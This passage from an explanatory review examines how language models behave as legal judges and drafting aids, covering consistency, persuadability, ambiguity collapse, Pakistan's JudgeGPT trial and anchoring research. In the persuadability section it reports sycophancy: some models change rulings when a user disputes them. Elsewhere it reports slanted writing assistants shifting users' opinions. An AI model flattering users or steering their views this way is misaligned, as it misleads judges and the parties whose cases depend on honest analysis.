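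Posner and Saran nevertheless think GPT-4o was probably the worse judge. Experienced judges sometimes depart from a rule because following it would be unjust or absurd, and a legal realist would regard this as part of the job. They also argue that if following precedent makes GPT-4o a better judge than the professionals, it makes law students better judges too, which hardly anyone believes. This second argument is inconclusive, because students may be better than judges at applying a supplied precedent within an hour and worse at most other things judges do, and the same could be true of a model.

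A better reason for caution is that, by their own description, the precedent was persuasive and not binding, so a judge could lawfully have rejected it after reading the arguments. A model that always follows the governing case does what the law requires when the question is settled, but here, following the one ruling in the file meant taking a side on an open question.

Posner and Saran repeated the test with six other models at two settings each, and with GPT-4o at two new settings. In 12 of these 14 reruns, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. The newest model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, could read the full documents, whereas GPT-4o had worked from summaries of the longest ones. Gemini's answers depended on precedent and not on the defendant's character.

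### A hundred identical answers

The war crimes case is unusual, so in *Silicon Formalism* (2026) Posner and Saran also gave GPT-5 an ordinary car accident case, which Daniel Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. The injured passenger and the driver lived in one state, and the accident happened in another. One state was always Kansas, which in the materials capped damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, and the other was Nebraska, which had no cap. The court had valued the passenger's pain and suffering at $750,000. The judge only had to decide which state's law applied.

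In half the versions, the judge sat in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that the law of the place where the accident happened applies. In the others, the judge sat in South Dakota, which uses a looser standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this standard to favor the law of the state where both people lived. They also varied which person was more sympathetic.

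Klerman and Spamann counted 52 percent of the human judges' decisions as correct, compared with all 200 of GPT-5's. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent, while older or smaller models ranged from 50 to 92 percent.

Posner and Saran question whether the South Dakota cases had one correct answer. The standard lists several factors, including where the injury happened and where the parties' relationship was centered, and its official comment calls the shared home state only "likely" to matter most. In a version where both people lived in Nebraska, one human judge chose Kansas law because the car rental, the crash and the medical treatment had all happened there, and called the shared home "trivial" by comparison. Posner and Saran think such a ruling may well have been lawful.

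If they are right, the experiment put an open question to GPT-5 100 times, and GPT-5 applied the law of the shared home state every time. The judges varied much more. When that state was Kansas, which caps compensation, only 18 to 33 percent of them applied its law, depending on which party was more sympathetic. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unfair to limit a badly injured person's compensation and used the discretion that the standard gave them.

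A clerk who checked GPT-5's answers against Gemini 3 Pro's would have found complete agreement. That agreement would be good evidence that the answer on the Wyoming rule was correct, because that question has a right answer, but on the South Dakota standard it could make a contested choice look settled.

Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy on the settled question. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from early 2025, always chose the shared home state, even in Wyoming, where that is plainly wrong.

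### Asking the same question again

Earlier models often gave different answers to the same question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, wrote 500 questions based on real cases. Each gave the facts and both sides' arguments and asked which party should win. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero, the least random setting. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 still sometimes changed which party they favored when given exactly the same text. For some models this happened on up to half the questions, according to Posner and Saran.

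The test used deliberately hard cases, drawn from appeals in which at least one judge had dissented. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) adds that a model must weigh every issue in a case to say who should win, whereas a question about the meaning of one word is much narrower. So when a model changes its answer in this test, the change doesn't show which point of law it was unsure about.

Posner and Saran found something similar when they later repeated their 100 runs of the war crimes case. They used the same settings, including one meant to make the random choices repeatable, and 24 rulings still changed. This hardly affected their study because the overall pattern stayed the same. But chambers would normally ask only once, and so would not know whether a second run would give a different ruling.

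Rewording a question can have the same effect. The law professor Jonathan Choi tested this for legal interpretation in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). Posner and Saran summarize his findings as showing that answers are highly sensitive to the phrasing of the prompt and that models disagree substantially with each other. They checked their own car accident result by rewriting the prompt in two ways, once telling GPT-5 that it was part of an experiment and once telling it to consider sympathy. It still gave the expected answer every time. This is reassuring about GPT-5 on one short problem, but they tried only two rewordings, and neither changed how the legal question was put.

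Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman point out in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that a chat window hides how much answers vary, because it shows only one final answer from one model. They also suspect that judges will turn to models mostly for difficult questions, where the models are more likely to fail.

### Better arguments, different winners

In a real case, a model would usually read briefs from both sides, and one brief may be much better than the other. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how much that difference matters. They used fifteen appeals on which judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 short arguments, covering both sides of every case. Twenty other set-ups acted as judges, most of them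 the same models or related ones with more or less time to reason. Each read the facts, the legal question and one argument from each side, then named a winner.

Because advocates were randomly assigned to parties, each would have won about half the time if the judge model had ignored the quality of the arguments. Instead, the stronger advocate won 58 to 70 percent of the time on average, depending on the judge model, and 63 to about 90 percent of the time in the most lopsided pairings.

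| Judge model | Gives its usual answer when it reads no arguments | Changes its answer when the parties' order is swapped | Better advocate's win rate in the most lopsided pairing | Changes its answer after reading only the other side's argument | Changes its answer after a user disputes it in the same chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 18% | 73% | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93% | 17% | 72% | 17% | 11% |
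| Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro | 92% | 11% | 67% | 7% | 10% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (chat version) | 92% | 16% | 90% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5 nano (minimal reasoning) | 72% | 58% | 63% | 82% | 77% |

The Gemini row combines two versions because Google withdrew the first one during the study. Only its advocate figure comes from Gemini 3 Pro.

The first column updates the earlier findings on instability. In the invented Texas voting case, a model favored strict scrutiny 55 percent of the time. On these fifteen cases, which had divided appeal judges, the leading models of late 2025 gave their usual answer more than 90 percent of the time. Asking again would therefore rarely have changed the answer, and nearly all chambers using the same model would have started from the same side.

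Most models also favored one party in most cases, regardless of who wrote the arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 significantly favored one side in 13 of the 15 appeals, and that side had won in court in only six of them. Fifteen cases are too few to say much about any model's legal judgment, but users could mistake such a consistent preference for knowledge of the right answer.

The order in which the parties and their arguments appear has no legal significance, but changing it changed some of every model's answers. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to the order and not to ordinary randomness, but the evidence for that is good for some models and weak for others. If a model gives its usual answer 92 percent of the time, two identical runs can disagree in up to about 15 percent of cases (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), which is more than the 11 percent in the Gemini row. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, randomness alone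 could explain at most 6 percent, so most of its 18 percent probably comes from the order.

GPT-5 nano probably could not tell which argument was better. It changed its answer more than half the time when the order changed, and it usually gave way when it read only one side. This would explain why neither advocate gained much, and why the model looks like the least persuadable in the table if one considers only the advocates' win rates.

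The test in the last column is closest to how a clerk uses a chatbot. Suttle and Lillis had the model decide a case without arguments, then continued the conversation with an argument for the side it had ruled against. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 55 percent of the time, but only 11 percent of the time when it read the same argument without its earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that can result from training models to be helpful. A clerk who already prefers one answer and argues for it could get a draft that agrees, and mistake that for independent support. The GPT-5.1 and Gemini models showed no such effect, so the problem is specific to certain models.

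### Should a legal argument be able to change the answer?

Suttle and Lillis acknowledge that judges should be open to persuasion, though they don't think there is a correct amount of it. The worry is that a party may win because it has the better writer rather than the better case. If a woman fined for riding a scooter writes her own brief and the city hires a specialist, the gap between them could be as large as the one between the advocate models.

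In all eight comparisons that Suttle and Lillis ran, an advocate model that could read the arguments from the real appeal beat the same model without them, though mostly by small margins. This suggests that legal content had some effect on the judge models. Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side was more likely to persuade a judge, and the graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the judge models did. The judge models also consistently found GPT-4o the weakest advocate, but neither graduate rated its arguments lowest, so the models were responding to something that these readers did not value.

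Arguments based mainly on a law's text won more often than those based mainly on its purpose. If the type of argument made the difference, that could hurt the scooter rider, whose best argument is that a ban on "vehicles" was meant for cars. But advocates may also argue from a law's purpose when its text is against them, in which case they lost because their position was weak. Suttle and Lillis accept that their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

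Good advocates influence human judges too, but the study did not include the same test on judges, so it can't show whether the models were influenced more.

### Ambiguity collapse

All these experiments told the model to pick a winner. A clerk might ask a more open question, such as what "landscaping" means, and still receive one answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) defines ambiguity collapse as a model settling on one meaning for a term that has several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the ways people normally debate and justify a meaning. The definition covers vague words as well as ambiguous ones, but excludes terms with one clearly correct sense in context.

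They accept that a model often has to choose an interpretation to be useful, and that people and institutions resolve ambiguity too, but they give three reasons for treating models separately. Models are cheap and always available, so one tendency can affect the answers to a very large number of questions. People are also more likely to treat a polished answer as final than as a colleague's opinion. Finally, a court settles a meaning under its own name, with reasons that others can criticize or appeal, which a chatbot's answer lacks.

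Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the example of *Snell*, the insurance dispute over whether installing a trampoline was "landscaping." In their view, asking a chatbot for the word's ordinary meaning assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can supply it. Grimmelmann and most other critics dispute the second assumption, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues dispute the first, so their objection would apply even to a perfectly reliable model. "Landscaping" could mean changing land for its appearance, maintaining its natural features or modifying the environment more generally. A judge would normally compare these meanings, consider policy and give public reasons for choosing one. ChatGPT's "yes" presented one such choice as a fact about English. They call this normative smuggling, because a judgment about what the word ought to cover is presented as a description.

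This account describes ChatGPT's answer well but is incomplete as an account of the case. Bard's answer did show the ambiguity, but Judge Newsom's summary hid it. Even when a tool presents several readings, its user can still reduce them to one.

The definition also assumes that several interpretations are legitimate. Dworkin would have denied this for many hard cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues set that debate aside, noting that even judges committed to the text mostly accept that some cases leave them a choice.

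### Why would a model settle on one reading?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues blame several pressures, including training a chatbot to be helpful, which they argue also rewards a single confident interpretation and penalizes hedging. Someone who asks whether a scooter is a vehicle may well prefer "yes" to two paragraphs of doubt, and a model trained on many such preferences would learn to answer "yes".

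The way people use models can also push them toward a single answer. Document-sorting software may accept only one label per document, and a chat window encourages people to ask one question and accept one answer. Prompts also leave things out. If a clerk does not mention which state the park is in or what the city wanted to prevent, the model will fill the gaps with whatever was common in its training text.

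Posner and Saran suggest a further cause specific to law. Models learn from judicial opinions and textbooks, which mostly present judges as following the law and seldom as making a choice. A model that imitates these opinions would tend to write as though the law dictated the result, even where the judges who wrote them had hesitated.

These explanations are plausible, but *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* does not test them. It is a conceptual paper that defines a problem, classifies the harms and illustrates them with examples from other people's work. It measures nothing itself and leaves it to later research to find out how often models collapse ambiguity in legal questions.

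### Do newer models offer several readings unprompted?

The experiments described here can't settle this question because the models had to give one result in each. Suttle and Lillis required the last line of every answer to contain only the winning party's name. A model that would otherwise have explained both sides had to choose one, as a judge does.

The available evidence is only suggestive. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Claude increasingly offer alternative phrasings when asked to rewrite a passage, but choosing a phrasing is different from choosing how to read a statute. Bard's table shows that even an early chatbot could offer two legal meanings without being asked, though one example can't show how often this happened.

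One of GPT-5's opinions in the South Dakota case shows how a model can mention the other side and still present the question as closed. The defendant relied on a Hawaii decision that had applied the law of the place of the accident, partly because the people involved had rented their car there. The facts were fairly close, since the car in the experiment was also a rental. The opinion dismissed the decision in half a sentence as "distinguishable and not controlling." Both descriptions are fair, because a Hawaii decision does not bind a court applying South Dakota law. But they also fit many authorities that a judge could reasonably choose to follow, and nothing else in the opinion would have shown a clerk that the judge had such a choice here.

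## Does an AI draft change what the judge decides?

A one-sided draft on an open question does little harm if the judge would have reached the same result without it. Researchers could test whether AI drafts change results by having judges decide the same open question with and without one, but nobody appears to have published that experiment. The closest study gave judges a real drafting tool but did not track who won their cases. Other researchers have measured how judges respond to an irrelevant number or a risk score, or how a writing assistant changes the opinions of people who are not judges.

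### How a draft could influence its reader

Researchers usually demonstrate anchoring, the influence of a first answer on later judgment, with numbers. *The Bizarre Effects of Anchoring*, a Volokh Conspiracy blog post by researchers who have tested the effect on judges, describes asking people whether the average college textbook costs more or less than $7,128.53. Nearly everyone says less, but people who have considered that absurd figure then give higher estimates of the real price than people who have not.

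Psychologists have offered three explanations. People may start from the number and adjust too little, because adjusting takes effort. Considering whether the number could be right may remind them of evidence for it, such as the most expensive textbooks they have seen. Or the number may change how other numbers look, so that $150 seems small.

The first two explanations fit a legal draft fairly well. A judge who edits a draft upholding the scooter fine starts from that result and has to make some effort to move away from it. Reading the draft also brings to mind mopeds, toddlers and other reasons to uphold the fine. The third explanation seems to fit only amounts. All the experiments on judges described in the post used numbers, so the idea that judges also anchor on a legal conclusion is only a reasonable guess.

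The effects of automation bias, or accepting a machine's output without proper checking, can persist after people stop using the machine. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which participants classified images of tissue samples in a simulated medical diagnosis, with help from a fictitious AI system that made noticeable mistakes. They followed its wrong recommendations and repeated the same errors when they later worked without it.

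Checking a draft on an open question may turn up nothing to correct, so a judge could form a view before reading it, as Quebec's self-assessment form encourages. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes a similar test, in which participants judged whether a group of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They switched in about 33 percent of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, and almost never where it agreed. Classifying faces differs greatly from interpreting a statute, and switching can be sensible if the AI is likely to be right. But the result suggests that people who decide first can still be influenced by what they read next.

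### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with Pakistan's judiciary to build a drafting chatbot called JudgeGPT. They tested it with 1,559 judges from 118 trial courts, about half of the country's trial judges, whom they randomly assigned to three groups.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT account | Training | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
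|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access and targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work | 56 | 212 |
| Access and general training | 180 | Yes | A general course on technology and law | 10 | 25 |
| Control | 182 | No | The same general course | – | – |

The last two columns compare each group with the control group. Judges who were only given access to the tool used it little, and most of the trial's findings concern the judges who also learned how to use it.

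JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, which are now well behind the best available. When a judge asks a question, the software chooses search terms and searches 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes, divided into short passages. It gives the model the question and the ten passages whose words best match the search terms. The model then writes an answer with footnotes that link to the passages.

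The model also follows standing instructions that judges cannot see or edit. Its instructions are to help with research, summaries, drafting and translation, and to cite only the cases it has received. They do not include reporting conflicting rulings, so when two appeal courts have answered a question in opposite ways, the judge may learn of the conflict only if passages from both rulings are among the top ten. Posner and Saran's war crimes experiment suggests this could matter, because GPT-4o ruled differently depending on which precedent was in the file.

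Pakistan publishes court statistics by district rather than by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges in the first group to receive targeted training, in early 2024. In the median district, where that share was about a fifth, they estimated that the courts resolved 1,848 more cases a year, a gain of 6.3 percent. This effect is surprisingly large, because if the trained fifth produced the whole gain, each of those judges resolved nearly a third more cases. The statistics also cover only one year after the training, so the exact figure may not hold up. Judges did not report working longer hours.

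Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1 percent. This drop is too small and uncertain to count as an improvement, but it is some evidence that the judges were not rushing out bad rulings.

Mehmood and colleagues also collected about 4,000 opinions that judges had written before and after the training. Software that detects AI-generated text found more of it in the later opinions of judges with access to JudgeGPT, so the tool's text was probably ending up in rulings. A GPT model compared earlier and later opinions by the same judge, without being told which was which. It chose the later opinion as better in about 59 percent of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42 percent for the control group.

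A GPT model might favor prose that another GPT model helped to write. As a check, two Pakistani lawyers compared some of the same pairs. They agreed with the model about as often (70.6 percent) as with each other (73.0 percent). Readability and length hardly changed. So the evidence suggests writing quality did not fall and may have improved.

The chat logs are the most informative evidence about influence. Nearly 60 percent of the judges' prompts sought information, such as an explanation of a law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already reached a conclusion and wanted the tool to write, edit or format the text. In another fifth, the judge left substantive work to the tool, asking it to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order with little guidance.

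That last fifth is high, given that the training on the tool stressed that judges should keep control of the decision. One reason may be that Pakistani trial judges have little research and drafting support, and the country has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people.

Targeted training led judges to ask JudgeGPT for more summaries and text improvement, and to ask it fewer general legal questions not tied to a particular law or precedent. They also more often made the decision themselves and had the tool carry it out. Mehmood and colleagues regard this as the safer pattern, and it surely is safer with respect to hallucinations.

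The pattern is less clearly safer on an open question, because the categories describe individual prompts. Suppose a judge asks JudgeGPT whether the word "vehicle" covers scooters and gets one confident answer. An hour later, the judge asks it to draft an order upholding the fine. The logs would show a request for information followed by an instruction from a judge who had already decided, although the tool may have supplied the conclusion. Nobody can tell how often this happened without knowing what the judges thought before their first prompt.

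Mehmood and colleagues did not examine whether JudgeGPT changed who won on open legal questions. The appeal rate can't show this, because every contested case has a loser who could appeal. If the tool had switched the winner from tenant to landlord in a hundred close cases, the tenants might have appealed instead of the landlords, leaving the rate unchanged.

The trial also has no data yet on whether higher courts reversed the judges' rulings. Appeals in Pakistan can take years, and the appeals in the statistics went to other judges within the trial-court system. Reversals will be useful evidence about mistakes, but they will be harder to interpret on open questions, where the higher court may just have preferred another defensible answer.

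Mehmood and colleagues scored the language of the opinions for bias against women and in favor of Islam and found no significant change. They note that this result does not rule out every form of biased decision.

About a quarter of the judges knew of tools like ChatGPT when the study began, but by the follow-up survey 55 percent of the control group said they frequently used generative AI. The trial therefore compared JudgeGPT with whatever those judges were already using. If other chatbots also influence judges, this comparison would understate the effect of AI.

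### How easily other things sway judges

A misleading starting point can sway even experienced judges, although weighing other people's arguments is their job. *Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five well-known errors of judgment, including anchoring and framing. Each significantly affected the judges' decisions, although judges resisted framing somewhat better than lay people do.

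Framing means that people choose differently depending on whether the same options are described as gains or losses. As Rachlinski and Wistrich explain in *Gains, Losses, and Judges*, people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, so their preferences depend on what they see as their starting point. A draft in the scooter case could describe cancelling the fine as taking $150 from the city's park budget or as returning $150 to the rider. Both descriptions are accurate, so a clerk checking the draft would have no reason to object to either.

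The anchoring results are more striking. In one experiment, some federal judges first ruled on a frivolous motion claiming that a serious injury case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that type of federal case. They then awarded 29 percent less than judges who had not seen the motion. Judges in another experiment knew they were supposed to disregard settlement offers, but the offers still affected their awards.

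Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, tested more than 600 trial judges in three countries. They found that judges gave shorter sentences when they had to sentence in months instead of years, and that a cap on damages increased the compensation judges awarded.

In one test, researchers asked 526 judges to fine a bar that had broken a noise ordinance. Half the judges read that the bar was named Roadhouse 58, after its street address, and their median fine was $1,000. The other half read that it was named Roadhouse 11,866, and their median fine was $1,683. Seven judges set the fine at exactly $11,866.

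These judges decided hypothetical cases without briefs or a hearing. But the experiments are still relevant to indeterminate law, because the law often leaves the choice of an amount open, as when a city may collect "a just amount, up to $500." A drafting tool that proposes $400 gives the judge the type of number that moved judges in every one of these tests. The evidence that a draft could steer a judge is therefore strongest for fines, damages and sentences, and weaker for a choice between two legal tests.

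The researchers found no easy remedy. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the only sure one is never to learn the misleading number, and a second number on the other side does not cancel the first, because people tend to focus on one of them. Sentencing guidelines and other sensible limits help by restricting how far any anchor can move the result.

### What risk scores did to bail decisions

Courts have used computer-generated advice, called risk scores, for years. The scores are based on facts such as age and criminal record and are meant to predict whether an arrested person will miss court or commit a crime if released. Researchers ran a randomized trial of the scores in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In half the hearings, the official deciding on release saw the scores and a recommendation. The official could require cash bail or allow a signature bond, which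 lets the person go without paying.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyzed interim data from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. The official's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases when the official had not seen it and in 75.5 percent when the official had. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, and the official still rejected it in about a quarter of cases. The decisions did not become more accurate, as judged by how people would have behaved if released.

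The effect was larger for people with high scores, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the final results. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, 45 percent received a signature bond when the official saw the scores, compared with 58 percent when the official did not. But the scores made no measurable difference to new crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. The researchers' best guess is that the scores did not predict risk well and bail rarely changed people's behavior.

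Some arrested people had to pay because of a score, an important change for them that did not appear in the later statistics. JudgeGPT could likewise have changed judges' decisions even though the appeal rate stayed steady.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that the interim Dane County data cover only one judge. They also suspect that the design understated how much judges would rely on scores in normal use. A judge who sees scores in only half of the cases may largely ignore them to treat everyone consistently, but may rely on them more once every file has one. This argument rests on mathematical models and simulations and has not been tested in its own trial, but it would apply equally to a pilot that gave chambers an AI tool for only some cases.

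Results from other places vary. A review in Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), *Building a Better Lawyer*, describes a randomized trial in Polk County, Iowa, where risk scores pushed some bail decisions toward leniency and others toward severity. In Virginia, judges who received scores at sentencing departed from them in favor of young defendants but gave Black defendants less of that leniency. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, conclude from a wider review that scores have had at most modest effects on judges, who often overrode them and showed little sign of automation bias. In Virginia, the scores' influence shrank over time.

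This evidence is the best reason to doubt that AI drafts will take over judges' decisions, because it comes from real judges and defendants. But a draft is probably more influential than a score. A judge can reject a score without extra work, while a judge who rejects a draft has to find or write another. A draft also gives an argument, which a score does not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors in setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. So judges who resist a number from a machine may still defer to advice from a source they are used to trusting.

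### Writing with a slanted assistant

Nielsen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints, the documents that start lawsuits. Each student received a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting, both, or neither. Highlighting reduced the time students needed by about 30 percent without lowering the quality of their work, while summaries alone made no difference. This is mildly reassuring about AI as a reading aid, but the students were finding passages and judging how good a complaint was, so the experiment provides little evidence about drafting or about deciding who should win.

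Experiments on writing assistants come closer to drafting, although they involve ordinary people and public issues. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) first described two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about a public issue while an assistant suggested sentence endings that favored one side. In a survey afterwards, participants' own views had moved toward that side, and most had not noticed the assistant's bias.

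Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* describes a study that *Science Advances* published in March 2026. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the AI suggestions from shifting their opinions. The suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers think this is because people partly persuade themselves when they write the words.

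If the same is true in chambers, a clerk who builds a memo from an AI assistant's suggestions may be more affected than a judge who reads a finished memo. The clerk would then sincerely defend the result when the judge asked about it.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by interviewing 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and by analyzing logs from 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. An opinionated assistant offered a suggestion whenever the writer paused for about two seconds, often before they had finished thinking of their own points. Writers began to judge the suggestions instead, accepting those they could agree with and building on them.

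Bhat and colleagues found that topics the assistant raised were more likely to appear in the final essay, even after accounting for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt in full control because they could edit anything. Judges truthfully give the same assurance when they say they review every draft, but their review does not show that the draft had no influence on them.

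These assistants were deliberately slanted, and a court would not knowingly buy such a tool. But a tool can also shift opinions without anyone intending it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes a test in which nine language models either drafted social media posts from a person's argument or improved posts a person had already written. The instructions did not ask the models to take a side, but their versions shifted opinions systematically in one direction. This casts some doubt on the assumption in the Pakistani training that improving text is a low-risk use. A judge who asks a tool to make a paragraph clearer may get back one that is also slightly more certain or slightly more favorable to one party.

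*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) reviews recent studies of people writing with AI and calls the results mixed on whether bias carries over. In an experiment by Baumler and Daumé, writers kept producing stereotyped stories even when the model suggested words that went against the stereotype. Another experiment, in which students wrote peer reviews in German, found no bias in the students' text, probably because the assistant's suggestions were unbiased. The review also describes a 2025 experiment in which politically biased models changed both participants' opinions and how they allocated resources.

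Judges have more training than these participants, usually read arguments from both sides, and have to explain their decisions publicly. Any of these differences could reduce the effect, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Is an AI draft any different from a clerk's?

Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, argues in *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it* (2026) that every objection to AI drafting applies equally to law clerks and staff attorneys. They have drafted rulings for over a century, judges have revised and signed them, and nobody has accused those judges of giving up their authority. Meanwhile, a mother may wait fourteen months for a ruling on a motion that no one has had time to read.

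She is right that an AI draft should be compared with what a busy court would otherwise produce, which may be a hurried ruling or none at all. The Pakistani results support her on speed. Her comparison also shows that rules are inconsistent when they prohibit AI drafts on principle but never mention clerks' drafts.

Courts have long accepted this kind of influence from clerks, but that doesn't show the influence is small. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge (and not the Posner who tested GPT-4o), wrote in 1985 that whoever does the basic drafting "will have a big impact on the final product." Molloy (2019), in *Designated Hitters, Pinch Hitters, and Bat Boys*, quotes that remark and reports a general belief that the first person to look at a legal problem can significantly affect the outcome. Molloy, a federal trial judge in Montana, found plenty of writing on Supreme Court clerks, some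 on appeals court clerks and little on federal trial court clerks. So researchers have not measured the influence of clerks well either.

Molloy also quotes a 1995 complaint that young clerks persuade judges of points the parties never had a chance to address. Lawyers now make the same complaint about chatbots, and McCormack could fairly say it isn't new. But a tool still differs from a clerk in three ways that matter on open questions.

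**One model can serve many chambers.** Suppose 200 judges face the scooter question and, without a draft, half would rule for the city and half for the rider. Suppose also that a draft changes the mind of one in ten judges who would otherwise have disagreed with it. If each judge's clerk writes the draft and the drafts are evenly divided, five judges switch to the city's side and five to the rider's, so the total stays at 100 for each.

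If all 200 judges use the same tool, and it drafts for the city 90 percent of the time, then 90 of the 100 judges who lean toward the rider receive a draft for the city, and nine of them change their minds. Of the 100 who lean toward the city, ten receive a draft for the rider and one changes. The city wins 108 cases and the rider 92, although the tool influenced each judge no more than a clerk would have. These numbers are invented, but a 90 percent lean is realistic. Leading models gave their usual answer at least that often on the divided appeals that Suttle and Lillis tested.

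This effect would be weaker if judges used several tools. Federal judges surveyed by Jaitley and colleagues named a range of them, including ChatGPT, Claude and Westlaw's AI, according to the business news site PYMNTS. But different products can run on the same model, and different models can share a leaning. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for example, both always chose the law of the shared home state. Courts are also starting to adopt tools centrally. In 2025, the Michigan Supreme Court began using Learned Hand, the tool adopted in Los Angeles, according to an editor's note to McCormack's article.

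A judge can question a clerk as a colleague. A judge can also ask a chatbot follow-up questions, but it is harder to know how much to trust the replies. Some of the models that Suttle and Lillis tested often switched sides when a user disputed their answer, so a model's change of position may be weaker evidence than a clerk's that the judge made a better argument.

When a model explains its draft, it generates new text that may not describe what produced the draft. Clerks' explanations can also be incomplete, as judges' can. None of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned the defendant's character, though it seems to have affected their rulings. But a clerk remembers doing the research, and the judge has come to recognize the ways the clerk can be wrong. All 26 federal judges Molloy interviewed believed in an "August Effect," a period of poor judgment when new clerks arrive, and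 they supervise new clerks more closely. A vendor, however, can replace the model behind a drafting tool at any time without the judge noticing.

**The judge did not choose the tool's leanings.** Molloy's judges described hiring clerks as a very personal choice, made after interviews. A judge can pick a clerk who shares her approach to law or one who will argue with her. Either way, she knows something about the person whose draft she is reading. The judges using JudgeGPT could not see its instructions, and even a judge who subscribes to a chatbot herself has probably never learned which way it leans on an open question.

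This last difference partly favors the tool. A court can have software draft the same case a hundred times with the parties' names swapped, which it can't ask of a clerk, and so it could discover a leaning that no judge would notice from a single draft.

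## Can a tool tell that a legal question is open?

A court that had software draft the same case a hundred times could also use the results to look for open questions. If the drafts reach different results, the law may support more than one answer. Software could also search for conflicting rulings or have the model rate its confidence. Any of these signals could alert a clerk to a problem they had missed. But they all miss some open questions and flag some settled ones, and none can show that a question is settled.

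### Conflicting authorities

The most useful sign that a legal question is open is a pair of rulings that answer it differently, like the two appeal rulings on scooters, because a clerk can read them.

A search tool that matches words, like JudgeGPT's, may miss the second court's ruling if that court wrote about "motorized devices" rather than "scooters." If no court has ruled on scooters yet, the tool has no ruling to find.

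The tool can also report a conflict that has ended. Suppose the state's highest court has since agreed with the first appeal court. The two older rulings still contradict each other, but the question is settled. Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues (2025) warn in *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* that a case may closely match a query and still be legally irrelevant because a later decision overruled or limited it. The tool therefore needs data on each ruling's court, date and later history.

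Lawyers usually get that history from commercial citation services, which can make mistakes, according to *Validate Your Authority* (2026). The paper tests how well language models classify what later courts did to a precedent. The category matters because the moped ruling is still law for mopeds if a court distinguishes it on the ground that scooters are lighter, but not if a higher court overrules it.

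Models often missed overruled cases even when they had the full text of the overruling opinion. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. Each model read the later opinion and had to name the cases that opinion overruled. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro named every overruled case in 73 percent of the pairs and GPT-5 in 71 percent. One model read *Payne v. Tennessee*, which overruled two earlier decisions, and named only one of them. A drafting tool that made this mistake would treat the other decision as good law and report a conflict with *Payne* that does not exist.

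When Zhang and colleagues instead named both cases and asked whether one had overruled the other, GPT-5 was right 75 percent of the time and Gemini 42 percent. GPT-5 also did much worse on old cases. It found the overruled precedent in 82 percent of pairs decided since 1954 but in 35 percent of those from 1810 to 1881. Newer models probably do better.

*CaseFacts* (2026), a test of legal fact-checking, had to find contradictions between cases to build its "overruled" category. A standard model for detecting contradictions was inadequate, so the researchers picked out pairs of similar claims and gave a language model the dates of both rulings to establish which came first. Dates help when a court has changed its mind, but not with the scooter rulings, because an appeal court's decision does not overrule an earlier one by another court of equal rank.

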